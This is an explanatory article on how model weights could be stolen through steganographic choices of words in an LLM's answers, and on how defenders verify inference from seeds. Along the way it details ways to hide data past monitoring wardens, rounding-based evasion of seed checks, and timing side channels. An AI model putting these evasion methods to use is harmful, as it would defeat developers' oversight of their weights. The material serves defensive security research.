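# Model weight exfiltration as a security game, and what a verifier must trust

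## How a model's weights could leave through its own answers

A large language model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, that are produced by training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. *Exfiltration* means moving data out of a protected data centre without permission, and the weights are among the data most worth protecting for an AI developer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief could run the stolen model on outside machines without the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

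Most ways to steal a model's weights also work on other kinds of data. An intruder might phish an employee, copy a backup or carry out a disk. Running a language model creates an additional route through its answers. A company that sells access to a model has to send customers an enormous volume of answers, and an attacker who controls the machine that writes them can hide pieces of the weights in their wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this theft as a security game and proposes a way to limit it.

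### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary may contain some 200,000 of them. For each new token, the model processes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that after "The weather today is" the probabilities are 0.5 for "sunny", 0.3 for "cold" and 0.2 for "mild". A program called the sampler picks one of these tokens at random according to their probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

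The sampler's randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that expands a short string, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the generator yields 0.62 at this position. If the sampler gives "sunny" the interval from 0 to 0.5, "cold" the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 and "mild" the rest, the answer continues with "cold". So although many answers look possible, the prompt, the model and the seed together almost completely determine the answer. Small differences in rounding can still change the sampler's choice occasionally, because processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

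The *inference server* is the machine that holds the weights and does all of this. Users never connect to it directly. Their questions go to a gateway, which passes them to the inference server and sends the answers back. The gateway doesn't need the weights. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the inference server completely and can rewrite any message before it leaves. They also assume that an outside accomplice, who looks like any other customer, chooses the prompts and collects the replies. But the gateway is the only way out, and every outgoing message must belong to some incoming question. The attacker must therefore get the weights, a very large file, past the gateway in the form of answers.

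### Large files and larger traffic

The defender's main advantage is the size of the file. Emails and source code, the usual targets of espionage, are small enough to copy out in moments, while the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research in 2024, therefore proposes a hard cap on the total amount of data that can leave the inference servers. If the only cable out of the building can carry 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who fully controls every machine inside still cannot take out more than that. The proposal is attractive because it does not depend on keeping the intruder out, and because counting bytes on a cable is a simple job that several independent devices can do at once.

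However, a cap cannot be lower than the traffic that customers pay for, so its effectiveness depends on how much text a model emits relative to its own size. Greenblatt argued that the two might be of similar magnitude, because a developer that expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it saw in training would usually do better to spend more on training. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a rule of thumb for spending a training budget well, a model has about one parameter for every twenty training tokens. Together, these points suggest that lifetime output exceeds the model's size by a few orders of magnitude at most. Greenblatt called the ratio the main uncertainty and gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence. In the forum discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration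 with upload limits*, the reply to a sceptical reader described comparable scale as "a core assumption" of the method.

Anthropic adopted the idea in May 2025 as one of more than a hundred new security controls. It singled out these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outgoing traffic) as unusual and experimental. The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. Setting the limits also had a side benefit, because the company first had to find out where its data goes. The limits are still listed first among the controls in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, which refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". They appear again in the company's next such report, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026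 Risk Report* (2026).

A provider's daily text output now appears to be roughly as large as a model's weights, which is bad for the defender. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimated that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. At that rate, a cap high enough to let customers' answers through would also let the whole model through in about a day. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, by a guessed factor of four. A reader of the post used Google's published token counts to estimate 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, against weights of 1 to 10 terabytes. Both calculations could be far off, but they give similar ratios.

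Another reader objected that a theft in one day would require every request to OpenAI to fail for 24 hours, and that somebody would surely notice. Rinberg agreed. The one-day figure describes an attacker who uses the whole connection to send raw weights and does not care about being discovered. A cap on outgoing data prevents a theft from finishing before anyone can react. Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap, which gives people more time to respond. On real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and co-workers used a small language model to compress text to 18% of its size, and to 9% after tuning the model to the subject. The 9% figure would allow a cap about eleven times tighter. Some data must still leave for customers to get answers, though, and counting bytes does not reveal whether that data contains stolen weights.

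### Hiding data in the choice of words

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must hide the stolen data in answers that customers will accept. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called *steganography*. A classic method alters the least significant bits of the pixels in a photograph, which makes no visible difference. Text can hide data too. Suppose the inference server has to tell a customer about a delivery, and can choose between "Hello" and "Hi", "parcel" and "package", and "soon" and "shortly" without changing the meaning. The attacker and the accomplice agree beforehand that the first word of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1. The server can then answer the customer properly and leak three bits of the weights in the same sentence. "Hello, your parcel will arrive soon" means 000, and "Hi, your parcel will arrive shortly" means 101.

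The capacity of such a channel depends on how many acceptable tokens the attacker can choose from at each position. Three choices between two words give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences, and picking one of eight conveys three bits. A free choice among *k* equally acceptable tokens carries log₂ *k* bits, and these bits add up over the positions of a response. Two acceptable tokens give one bit, four give two bits, and a vocabulary of 200,000 gives about 17.6 bits if every token is acceptable. Where only one token is acceptable, the attacker can send nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0.

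If the hidden message must leave no statistical trace, the attacker must also use each token as often as an honest model would. The average number of hidden bits per token then drops to the entropy of the distribution, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. In the weather example this is 1.49 bits, slightly less than the log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of a free choice among three words. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so at one hidden bit per token the attacker would need eight trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, that is roughly sixteen days of the traffic in Rinberg's estimate, if every answer could be used.

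Researchers have disagreed about how much of this capacity a real attacker could exploit. Greenblatt expected the usable fraction to be small, partly because the known ways of marking text with several bits of data had very low rates if the mark had to survive paraphrasing. Those rates come from *watermarking*, a related technique that marks a text so that someone can later recognise its origin. A watermark has to survive editing, and Rinberg and colleagues put even the best schemes at about one bit per block of text, where a block is long enough to contain something like 128 bits of entropy. A thief's accomplice receives the text exactly as the server sent it, and steganography in that easier case can carry close to the full entropy of the response. The low rates of watermarks therefore offer little reassurance unless the defender paraphrases every answer on a machine that the attacker does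 not control.

Simple filters catch crude attempts to send weights out in answers. One kind searches outgoing messages for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits, but an attacker can evade it by mapping numbers to ordinary words. A better kind measures *perplexity*, the reciprocal of the geometric mean probability that a reference model gives to the tokens of a text. Perplexity is low for predictable prose and very high for gibberish. Karvonen (2024) proposed this test for outgoing traffic in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. The test would stop an attacker who wrote raw weights as random tokens at 17.6 bits per token.

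A perplexity filter would not stop the message about the parcel, because all eight versions are ordinary English with similar perplexity. An attacker who only chooses among likely tokens stays within the normal range. To tell the versions apart, a defender would have to know which one the model would have produced on that occasion. The seed almost completely determines this, so Rinberg and colleagues recompute answers from their recorded seeds instead of judging how natural they look.

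### Which thieves, and which theft

A developer must decide separately how strong an attacker to plan for. The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably thwart amateurs, and a system at SL2 can probably thwart most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 adds most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, in effect the intelligence services of major states. SL5 adds most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions. On this scale, Rinberg and colleagues aim to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay some groundwork for SL5.

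Anthropic's "ASL-3" is a level on the company's own scale, despite the similar name. It doesn't cover defence against nation-state attackers with novel methods, or against insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that defending against these groups would take more investment in security than it had made so far. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that no frontier developer had reached that level of defence. An attacker with complete control of an inference server may well come from one of the excluded groups.

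Someone can also take much of a model's value without copying its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called *distillation*, and developers often do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

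None of the defences described so far would help here. Every answer in such a campaign really did come from the model, so a recomputation from the seed would match. The volume is also modest. At a guess of a thousand tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to about 32 gigabytes of text, a few per cent of a terabyte. Defenders have to look at who is asking, or make the answers less useful as training material. Anthropic does the latter by summarising the model's reasoning before users see it and by paraphrasing some of the text that the model writes between steps of a task, though it calls this defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. Each legitimate or half-legitimate route that a developer closes also makes the weights themselves more tempting to steal, which Anthropic gives as one reason it expects them to become harder to protect.

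### Two meanings of "security game"

In game theory, a "security game" is a model of inspection and deterrence in which a defender with too few guards decides how often to check each target, and an attacker who knows the odds decides whether to strike. If the attacker gains *G* from success and loses *L* if caught, and the defender catches an attempt with probability *p*, then the attempt has a negative expected value when *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). This approach is weak for model weights because a foreign intelligence service might gain a great deal from success and lose almost nothing if caught, so *p* would have to be close to one. Research on exfiltration does use some of this thinking. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who must choose between a fast theft that is likely to be discovered and a slow one that may finish only when the model is out of date.

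The game in their title result is a cryptographic one, an experiment with fixed rules, two outcomes and no payoffs. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and has to get it to the accomplice inside a response. A *warden* is a rule that accepts or flags each response. The attacker wins if the warden accepts the response and the accomplice recovers the whole string. Blind guessing wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the warden counts as secure if no attacker can beat that probability by more than a small, stated amount, regardless of the attacker's motives or fear of being caught.

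## The exfiltration game, move by move

The game, which Rinberg and colleagues call Experiment 1, has two players, a warden and an attacker. The attacker consists of two algorithms. The *encoder* runs on the inference server and writes the response, and the *decoder* belongs to the accomplice outside and reads it. Once play has started, the encoder can pass nothing to the decoder except the response.

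The game has these parameters:

- *θ*, the model, together with the conversation so far, including the prompt.
- *n*, the number of bits that the attacker has to get out.
- *λ*, the length of the seed in bits.
- *ℓ*, the length of the response in tokens, and 𝒯, the vocabulary that the tokens come from.
- H, the hash function that expands the seed.
- 𝒟, the honest distribution, meaning the responses that an uncorrupted server could give to this prompt, with their probabilities.
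- 𝒲, the warden's rule, which outputs 1 to flag a response and 0 to accept it.

### The moves

The attacker prepares first, before knowing what it will have to send. The encoder and decoder may agree on anything, such as a codebook or a secret key of any length. They may also design their plan around the warden's rule, because a secure warden has to withstand every attacker, including one who has studied its rule.

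The game then draws an *n*-bit challenge *m* and a *λ*-bit seed *σ*, uniformly and independently at random.

The encoder receives both strings and writes a response. It does not have to run the model honestly, or at all.

Next, the warden examines the response, the prompt and the seed, but it never learns the challenge. If it flags the response, the game ends and the attacker loses. If it accepts, the response goes to the decoder, which outputs a guess *m′*. The attacker wins if *m′* = *m*, with all *n* bits correct.

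The game has two versions, which differ only in what the decoder receives. The decoder gets both the seed and the response in the basic version, but only the response in the restricted version. The encoder has the seed in both versions.

### What counts as secure

A warden is (α, ε)-*exfiltration secure* if it meets two conditions:

Pr[𝒲(*T*) = 1] ≤ α, for an honest response *T* drawn from 𝒟

Pr[the attacker wins] − 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε, for every attacker

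The number α limits how often the warden flags an honest response, and ε limits how far any attacker can improve on blind guessing. A warden can trivially meet the first limit alone by accepting every response, which prevents no theft, or the second alone by flagging every response, which leaves customers without answers.

The false-positive rate α applies to whole responses, and it can be far higher than the rate for tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest responses from four open models and found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of the tokens came out differently. But 41% to 87% of the responses contained at least one such token, so a warden that required an exact match would flag all of those honest responses.

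No warden can prevent a lucky guess, so the definition subtracts its probability, 2⁻ⁿ. This matters only for short challenges, since 2⁻ⁿ is practically zero when *n* is in the trillions. With *n* = 1, a blind guess wins half the time, so without the subtraction even a perfect warden would appear to fail half the time.

### A toy case with eight bits

Suppose the challenge has eight bits, giving 256 possible strings, and the warden accepts exactly four responses for the seed drawn. The encoder has to send one of these four. The decoder makes one guess for each possible response, so it can produce at most four different guesses. Since all 256 challenges are equally likely, the right one is among those guesses with probability at most 4/256, or about 1.6%. Blind guessing would succeed with probability 1/256, so the attacker's advantage is at most 3/256.

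The attacker can reach this limit. The encoder and decoder number the four accepted responses 00, 01, 10 and 11. The encoder sends the response whose number matches the first two bits of the challenge, and the decoder guesses the other six bits, succeeding with probability 1/64, or 4/256.

A warden that accepts 64 responses lets six bits through. The decoder guesses the other two, so it succeeds one time in four.

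| Responses accepted | Bits that one response can carry | Attacker's best chance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/256 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4/256 | 3/256 |
| 64 | 6 | 64/256 | 63/256 |
| 256 | 8 | 1 | 255/256 |

In general, a warden that accepts *k* responses limits the attacker's success rate to *k*/2ⁿ and advantage to (*k* − 1)/2ⁿ, as long as *k* is no larger than 2ⁿ. These limits don't depend on how clever the code is or how natural the responses sound.

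Shortening the list of accepted responses increases false positives. For example, rounding might cause honest runs with this seed to produce one response 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each. A warden that accepts all four has α = 0 and ε = 3/256. If it accepts only the most common one, it has ε = 0 but flags 3% of honest responses.

### What the decoder can do without the seed

The set of accepted responses depends on the seed. In the toy case, a decoder without the seed does not know which four responses the warden would accept, so it cannot tell which of them means 00. The attacker can get around this by having the encoder and decoder agree during preparation on a random two-bit label for every possible response. The encoder then searches the four accepted responses for one with the label it needs. Each has a one-in-four chance of matching, so the encoder finds one with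 probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. If the decoder had the seed, the encoder could send the two bits successfully every time.

This loss shrinks if the encoder can plan several responses together. Ten responses with four options each allow 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. If the attacker gives every combination a random 16-bit label, each label belongs to about 16 combinations, and the encoder almost always finds a usable one. The decoder receives 16 bits out of a possible 20 without seeing a seed. Withholding the seed from the accomplice is therefore a weak measure if the server can still work out the accepted responses in advance. The two bounds that Rinberg and colleagues prove for the restricted game also limit what the encoder may compute. They require a seed longer than the response too, since the encoder could otherwise write the seed into the response. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary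 of 200,000, that means a seed of more than 8,800 bits.

In both versions of Experiment 1, the encoder is *seed-aware*, meaning it knows what the seed prescribes. The restricted game therefore differs from the test in which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used a *seed-blind* attacker, an encoder that has to choose its tokens without that knowledge. Keeping the seed from the encoder requires a different architecture, such as one that moves the sampler to an isolated component. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that a seed would stay secret on a fully compromised server, so they also tested a seed-aware attacker.

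The game also favors the decoder by letting it know the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Rinberg and colleagues describe two ways an accomplice could have this knowledge before obtaining the model. The thieves may have stolen a small model earlier and now be using its responses to smuggle out a larger one. Or they may have distilled the large model on a narrow set of prompts, and send only those prompts. The attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built needed the interface to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with each response, which Anthropic's interface, for example, does not do. An attacker without these probabilities could use a slower code that relies on the words alone. A bound that holds against a decoder that knows the probabilities also covers this slower attack.

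### Why random bits can stand for weights

The game needs a random challenge, even though trained weights are not random, because the definition covers every attacker. If the prize were one particular file, some attacker would have a decoder with that file already built in and would win without receiving any data. Drawing the challenge after the attacker has prepared rules this out.

The substitution is also reasonable for real weights if *n* is the size of the file after compression. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that the shortest average length lossless compression can achieve is the data's entropy. Any regularity left in a compressed file would allow further compression, so a perfectly compressed file looks like random bits. The compressed size is the relevant one because a thief can compress the weights on the server and decompress them elsewhere.

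How much this saves depends on how the model stores its numbers. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits per weight: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which gives the number's rough size, and seven for the mantissa, which gives its digits. Most weights in a model are similar in size, so the exponents are very repetitive. *ZipServ* (2026), a paper on running models in compressed form, measured an exponent entropy of only 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three open models. Adding the eight bits for the sign and mantissa gives about 10.6 bits per weight instead of 16. The sign and mantissa hardly compress. *LCT* (2026) calculates that, for numbers drawn from a bell curve, compressing all 16 bits saves just 0.081 bits per number more than compressing the exponent alone.

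A terabyte of BF16 weights therefore shrinks to about two-thirds of a terabyte, and *n* falls from 8 trillion to about 5.3 trillion. *n* could be lower, since these figures are for compressing each weight separately, and a better compressor might exploit patterns between weights.

A thief does not need a perfect copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of its original size. This damages the model, but the thief can repair much of it with further training after the theft. The researchers used a billion tokens for this training, compared with 7 trillion in the model's original training. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same further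 training scored no better than chance, so the useful knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

Whether the result carries over to large models is less clear. A 7-billion-parameter version, compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might tolerate 160-fold compression, but for that model they measured only how far the compressed weights were from the originals, not what the restored model could do.

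The game can account for lossy compression if *n* is the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. If the fourteenfold figure held for a terabyte model, *n* would be about 0.6 trillion. But the game doesn't count partial success. In the toy case with four accepted responses, the decoder always learns two bits of the challenge for certain, yet nearly every attempt counts as a failure. A decoder that recovered all but one bit of a terabyte would also lose. Brown and colleagues make a similar but milder assumption, that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole.

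### From one response to a stream of traffic

Taken literally, the game describes a theft that cannot happen. A response of 500 tokens, each chosen freely from a vocabulary of 200,000, carries about 8,800 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. If *n* is 8 trillion, the attacker's chance of winning is at most 2 to the power of 8,800, divided by 2 to the power of 8 trillion, even with no warden. A warden that accepts everything would therefore be extremely secure under the definition.

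The definition becomes informative when *n* is close to the number of bits one response can carry. If a warden accepts 2⁵⁰ different 500-token responses, the bound on the advantage is almost 1 for a 50-bit challenge, so the warden provides no guarantee. The bound falls to about one in a thousand at 60 bits and about one in a million at 70 bits. One response can therefore carry 50 bits and hardly any more, and the useful result of the game is this rate of 0.1 bits per token.

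If the warden accepts at most *k* responses each time, a series of *M* responses has at most *k*ᴹ accepted versions and carries at most *M* log₂ *k* bits. In the toy case, four responses at two bits each can deliver the whole eight-bit challenge with certainty, even though a single response gives an advantage of only 3/256. A small ε per response therefore doesn't stop a patient attacker, so security has to come from the number of responses the theft requires. At 50 bits per response, stealing a terabyte takes 160 billion responses. A provider that sends out a terabyte of text per day produces about a billion 500-token responses, so the attacker would need 160 days of its entire traffic.

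An earlier version of the paper by Rinberg and colleagues defined the game over a stream of traffic. The attacker played *M* rounds, and the accomplice chose the prompt and seed for each. The warden could inspect at most *B*_I responses and raise at most *B*_A alarms. It won by raising an alarm on a dishonest response and lost if it exceeded either limit. The game didn't limit how much one response could carry, so an attacker could put the entire secret into a single response, which would escape inspection with probability (*M* − *B*_I)/*M*. With 1,000 responses and 100 inspections, the attacker would win nine times out of ten. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could do this in practice. The revised game includes the length of the response, which removes the problem, but it covers only one response at a time.

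Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft directly. Their formula for the number of days is

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits (not the number of rounds), *c* is the fraction that remains after compression, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of those bits that can hold hidden data. For a service that sends only text, they assume 240,000 bits per account per day, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would then take 6,000 days to steal at full size. Compressed to one thirty-second of that size, which they call extreme compression, it would take about 190 days. If the chance of discovery is 0.1% per day, as they also assume, this compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed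 from about 0.2% to 83%.

A warden that checks responses can reduce *s*, but it doesn't affect how well the weights compress or how many accounts the thief controls, so a defender needs other measures for those. The formula also simplifies the game by keeping the daily chance of discovery the same however much data the thief hides. In the game, that chance depends on what the thief sends.

### What the game leaves out

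The game fixes the prompt, but a real accomplice can send any prompt and will look for those that leave the server the most choice. A warden that accepts four responses to one prompt may accept thousands to another. To get a safe rate, the defender needs the size of the largest accepted set that an attacker can find, which may be much larger than the average over ordinary conversations. Rinberg and colleagues call the size of this set for adversarial prompts an open empirical question.

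The game also assumes that a flagged response is worth nothing to the attacker. This is true if the gateway holds every response until the warden has checked it. If the warden checks logs later, the accomplice has already read the response and keeps whatever it contained, so the flag can only help stop the rest of the theft. A single flag is also weak evidence of theft when honest responses sometimes trigger flags.

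The game excludes side channels. If the server can delay each token by one of two intervals that the accomplice can tell apart, it can send an extra bit per token, ten times the rate in the 50-bit example. The text can still be exactly what the seed determines, so the warden would find nothing wrong with it. Rinberg and colleagues recommend closing such channels separately, for instance by sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

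The game also does not cover a model that writes out its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. The honest model is the standard, so a replay would produce the same text and the model would pass.

Finally, a low leak rate protects a huge file but does little to protect a small secret. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran one seed-aware attack at about 0.03 bits per token, and their detector did not flag it within 250 responses. At that rate a terabyte would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or 17 responses of 500 tokens. The same channel could carry a customer's private prompts. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a small secret can even lead to the weights, because a thief might copy an encrypted backup of the model from a storage service and then need only the key. If the compromised server can access that key, *n* drops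 from trillions of bits to 256.

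## What steganography theory allows a warden to achieve

The warden in the exfiltration game comes from the *prisoners' problem*, a 1984 puzzle. Two accomplices in separate cells have to plan an escape through letters, which the warden passes on only if he can read them and they look innocent. He allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery, so the prisoners insist on authenticating what they write.

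Simmons (1985), who devised the puzzle at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that it grew out of arms control. Under a nuclear test ban, monitoring equipment in one country would send encrypted readings to another. The host country would decrypt each message and check that it contained exactly the expected reading. Simmons showed that this check was not enough. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same reading, the sender can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, so the message carries an extra bit even though it passes the host's check.

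Digital signatures offered much more room for hidden messages. In one scheme of the time, the signer picked a random number for each signature, so every message had an enormous number of valid signatures. Simmons replaced the random number with a secret message. The signed message then carried as many hidden bits as open ones, and the signature still passed verification. Thirty years later, *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) drew a general lesson about "the danger of choice". Malicious software can leak secrets through encryption that uses random numbers, but not through deterministic encryption that keeps track of its own state. A corrupted server has the same kind of choice when a language model samples its words.

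### Comparing two distributions

A warden who reads letters can only compare them with the way prisoners normally write. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated this as a statistical test between two distributions, P_C for an honest sender's messages and P_S for those of a sender who hides data. The *relative entropy* measures how far apart they are:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(*c*) log₂ [P_C(*c*) / P_S(*c*)]

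The sum runs over all possible messages *c*. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, in which case Cachin calls the scheme perfectly secure. If the sum is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an honest sender misses a dishonest one with probability at least 2^(−ε).

Suppose that a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and an honest server chooses among four replies:

| Reply | Honest probability | Hidden bits |
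|---|---|---|
| "It will arrive on Friday." | 1/2 | 0 |
| "It arrives on Friday." | 1/4 | 10 |
| "Expect it on Friday." | 1/8 | 110 |
| "You'll have it on Friday." | 1/8 | 111 |

Cachin describes a simple way to hide one bit. The attacker divides the replies into two groups of equal probability, here the first reply and the other three. The server masks the secret bit with a random bit it shares with the accomplice, and the result determines which group it replies from. It chooses among the replies in that group in their honest proportions. The masked bit is 0 half the time, so every reply appears exactly as often as it would from an honest server.

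The code in the last column carries more data. The server encrypts the stolen data with a key it shares with the accomplice, so that the result looks like a series of coin flips, and then sends the reply whose code matches the next bits. Coin flips start with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 and 111 an eighth of the time each. Each reply therefore appears as often as it would from an honest server, so the relative entropy is zero, and the accomplice receives 1.75 bits per reply on average.

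A greedier attacker could send 2 bits per reply, a quarter of a bit more, by using all four replies equally often, but this raises the relative entropy to 0.25. Over a long series of replies, the best test's chance of missing the theft then halves with about every four replies, so the warden soon detects it.

Cachin warned that such results depend on how accurately honest behaviour is modelled. If prisoners normally sent each other random bits, ordinary encryption would be perfectly secure, but no warden would allow that. Nobody knows the exact distribution of human letters, but a language model computes the probability of every token it might write. Knowing these probabilities helps the attacker at least as much as the warden, because the server can match the honest frequencies exactly.

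### Hiding from every efficient warden

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) showed that a sender does not need to know the probabilities of honest messages, as long as it can draw such messages and has a short shared key. The warden may draw as many honest messages as it likes and may even choose the secret that the sender hides. It then has to distinguish messages that carry the secret from honest ones in a feasible amount of time.

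The construction uses a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed procedure that here labels each reply 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the labels look like coin flips. In the simplest form, the server draws an honest reply and sends it if its label equals the next secret bit. Otherwise, it draws a second reply and sends that, whatever its label. The labelling changes after every reply.

To the warden, the decision to redraw looks like a coin flip, and the reply that arrives is an honest draw either way. A warden who could detect the thief could therefore also distinguish the labels from coin flips, which a pseudorandom function rules out. The accomplice uses the key to read the labels, about 66% of which are right in the parcel example. An error-correcting code can turn many unreliable bits into fewer reliable ones. Hopper and colleagues allow more redraws, which makes more labels right but can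 distort the frequencies of replies when there are few to choose from. Unlimited redraws would cut the frequency of the first parcel reply from 50% to 38%. The distortion becomes negligible for long replies that almost never recur.

Hopper and colleagues considered sampling honest messages the weakest point of their scheme. A human sender cannot easily answer the same letter twice as if the first answer had never happened, but a language model can do this as often as the attacker wants.

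Given this result, a cleverer statistical test is unlikely to help the warden. Secure steganography exists if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Rinberg and colleagues restate the theorem for a warden that flags a share α of honest responses. Some scheme is then flagged with probability at most α + δ, where δ is the small chance of telling the pseudorandom function from a random one.

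This version of the scheme carries nearly the *min-entropy* of the honest distribution, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely response. The parcel replies have a min-entropy of one bit. The encoder in this version may need an infeasible amount of computation, so the theorem shows what a warden cannot rule out but does not give the attacker a practical method.

### The most a hidden message can carry

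The theory also limits the attacker, since a scheme cannot reliably carry more bits than the entropy of its output. Rinberg and colleagues derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem. If replies with 1.75 bits of entropy could reliably convey 2 random bits each, one could compress random data by encoding it as replies and then compressing the replies, which is impossible. The code for the parcel replies therefore carries as much as any code can without changing their frequencies.

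Attackers can come close to this limit for more complicated sources too. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure scheme for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Its rate approaches the source's entropy as the blocks grow longer, even if the sender does not know the distribution. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) describes every perfectly secure scheme as a *coupling*, a table of joint probabilities for secret messages and replies in which each reply's column adds up to its honest probability. The table with the lowest entropy conveys the most information.

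Finding a good table is harder for a language model's whole vocabulary than for four replies. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), one method based on such tables makes some bit errors and is too slow for practical use with a full vocabulary. A defender shouldn't rely on this slowness, since faster methods keep appearing.

As in the exfiltration game, the limit also depends on the warden's rule. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) argue in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* that hidden capacity depends on both the channel and the detector. In one of their examples, a warden reads binary strings and flags any with more ones than zeros. This rule rejects at most half of all possible strings, which removes at most one bit of capacity, so a string of 500 symbols can still carry at least 499 bits. To reduce capacity substantially, a warden has to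 narrow the choice of symbols at nearly every position.

### What the seed changes

A warden with the seed can do this, because it can work out which reply an honest server would have sent. Suppose the sampler gives the first parcel reply the interval from 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.75, the third 0.75 to 0.875 and the fourth 0.875 to 1. If the seed yields 0.6, an honest server sends the second reply, "It arrives on Friday." A server that follows the code in the table instead sends whichever reply the stolen data requires. The two replies match 34% of the time, and the chance that they match ten times in a row is about one in 43,000. Each reply still appears with the right frequency, so a warden without the seed would notice nothing.

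Cachin's model can account for this kind of knowledge by letting the honest distribution depend on outside information, such as the news or the weather, and averaging the relative entropy over it. If the seed is the outside information and there is no rounding noise, an honest server sends one particular reply with certainty. The average relative entropy of the parcel code then rises from 0 to Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*) = 1.75 bits, which equals the amount of data hidden in each reply. The warden doesn't need the attacker's secret key or any idea of what the hidden bits mean.

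A server that knows the seed can avoid detection by hiding data only where honest runs disagree. Suppose the seed yields 0.5001, so close to the border between two replies that rounding produces the first in 40% of honest runs and the second in 60%. By choosing between them in these proportions, the server can hide up to 0.97 bits. If one reply in fifty is this close to a border and the others are determined, the average capacity is about 0.02 bits per reply, roughly a ninetieth of the original 1.75.

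The impossibility result still applies to this remainder. With the seed, the warden compares each reply with a much narrower distribution of honest replies, but the server can still sample from that distribution by repeating the computation. Hopper and colleagues require more than one bit of min-entropy in each block of messages, which the server could achieve in this example by treating a hundred or so replies as one block. No efficient test could then distinguish the theft from honest rounding. To reduce the leak further without more false alarms, the defender has to make the computation more repeatable.

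### Reverse firewalls

Some cryptographers have tried to stop compromised machines from leaking without having to detect the leak. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) responded to Edward Snowden's disclosures that the US National Security Agency had intercepted hardware on its way to customers and tampered with it. Their reverse firewall is a device between a user's computer and the outside world that may alter every message passing through.

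This works for protocols whose messages have many equivalent forms. With some kinds of encryption, for example, anyone can mix fresh random numbers into a ciphertext to get a different ciphertext with the same content. A corrupted computer could hide a secret in its choice of ciphertext, as Simmons's sender did. The firewall replaces that ciphertext with a random equivalent.

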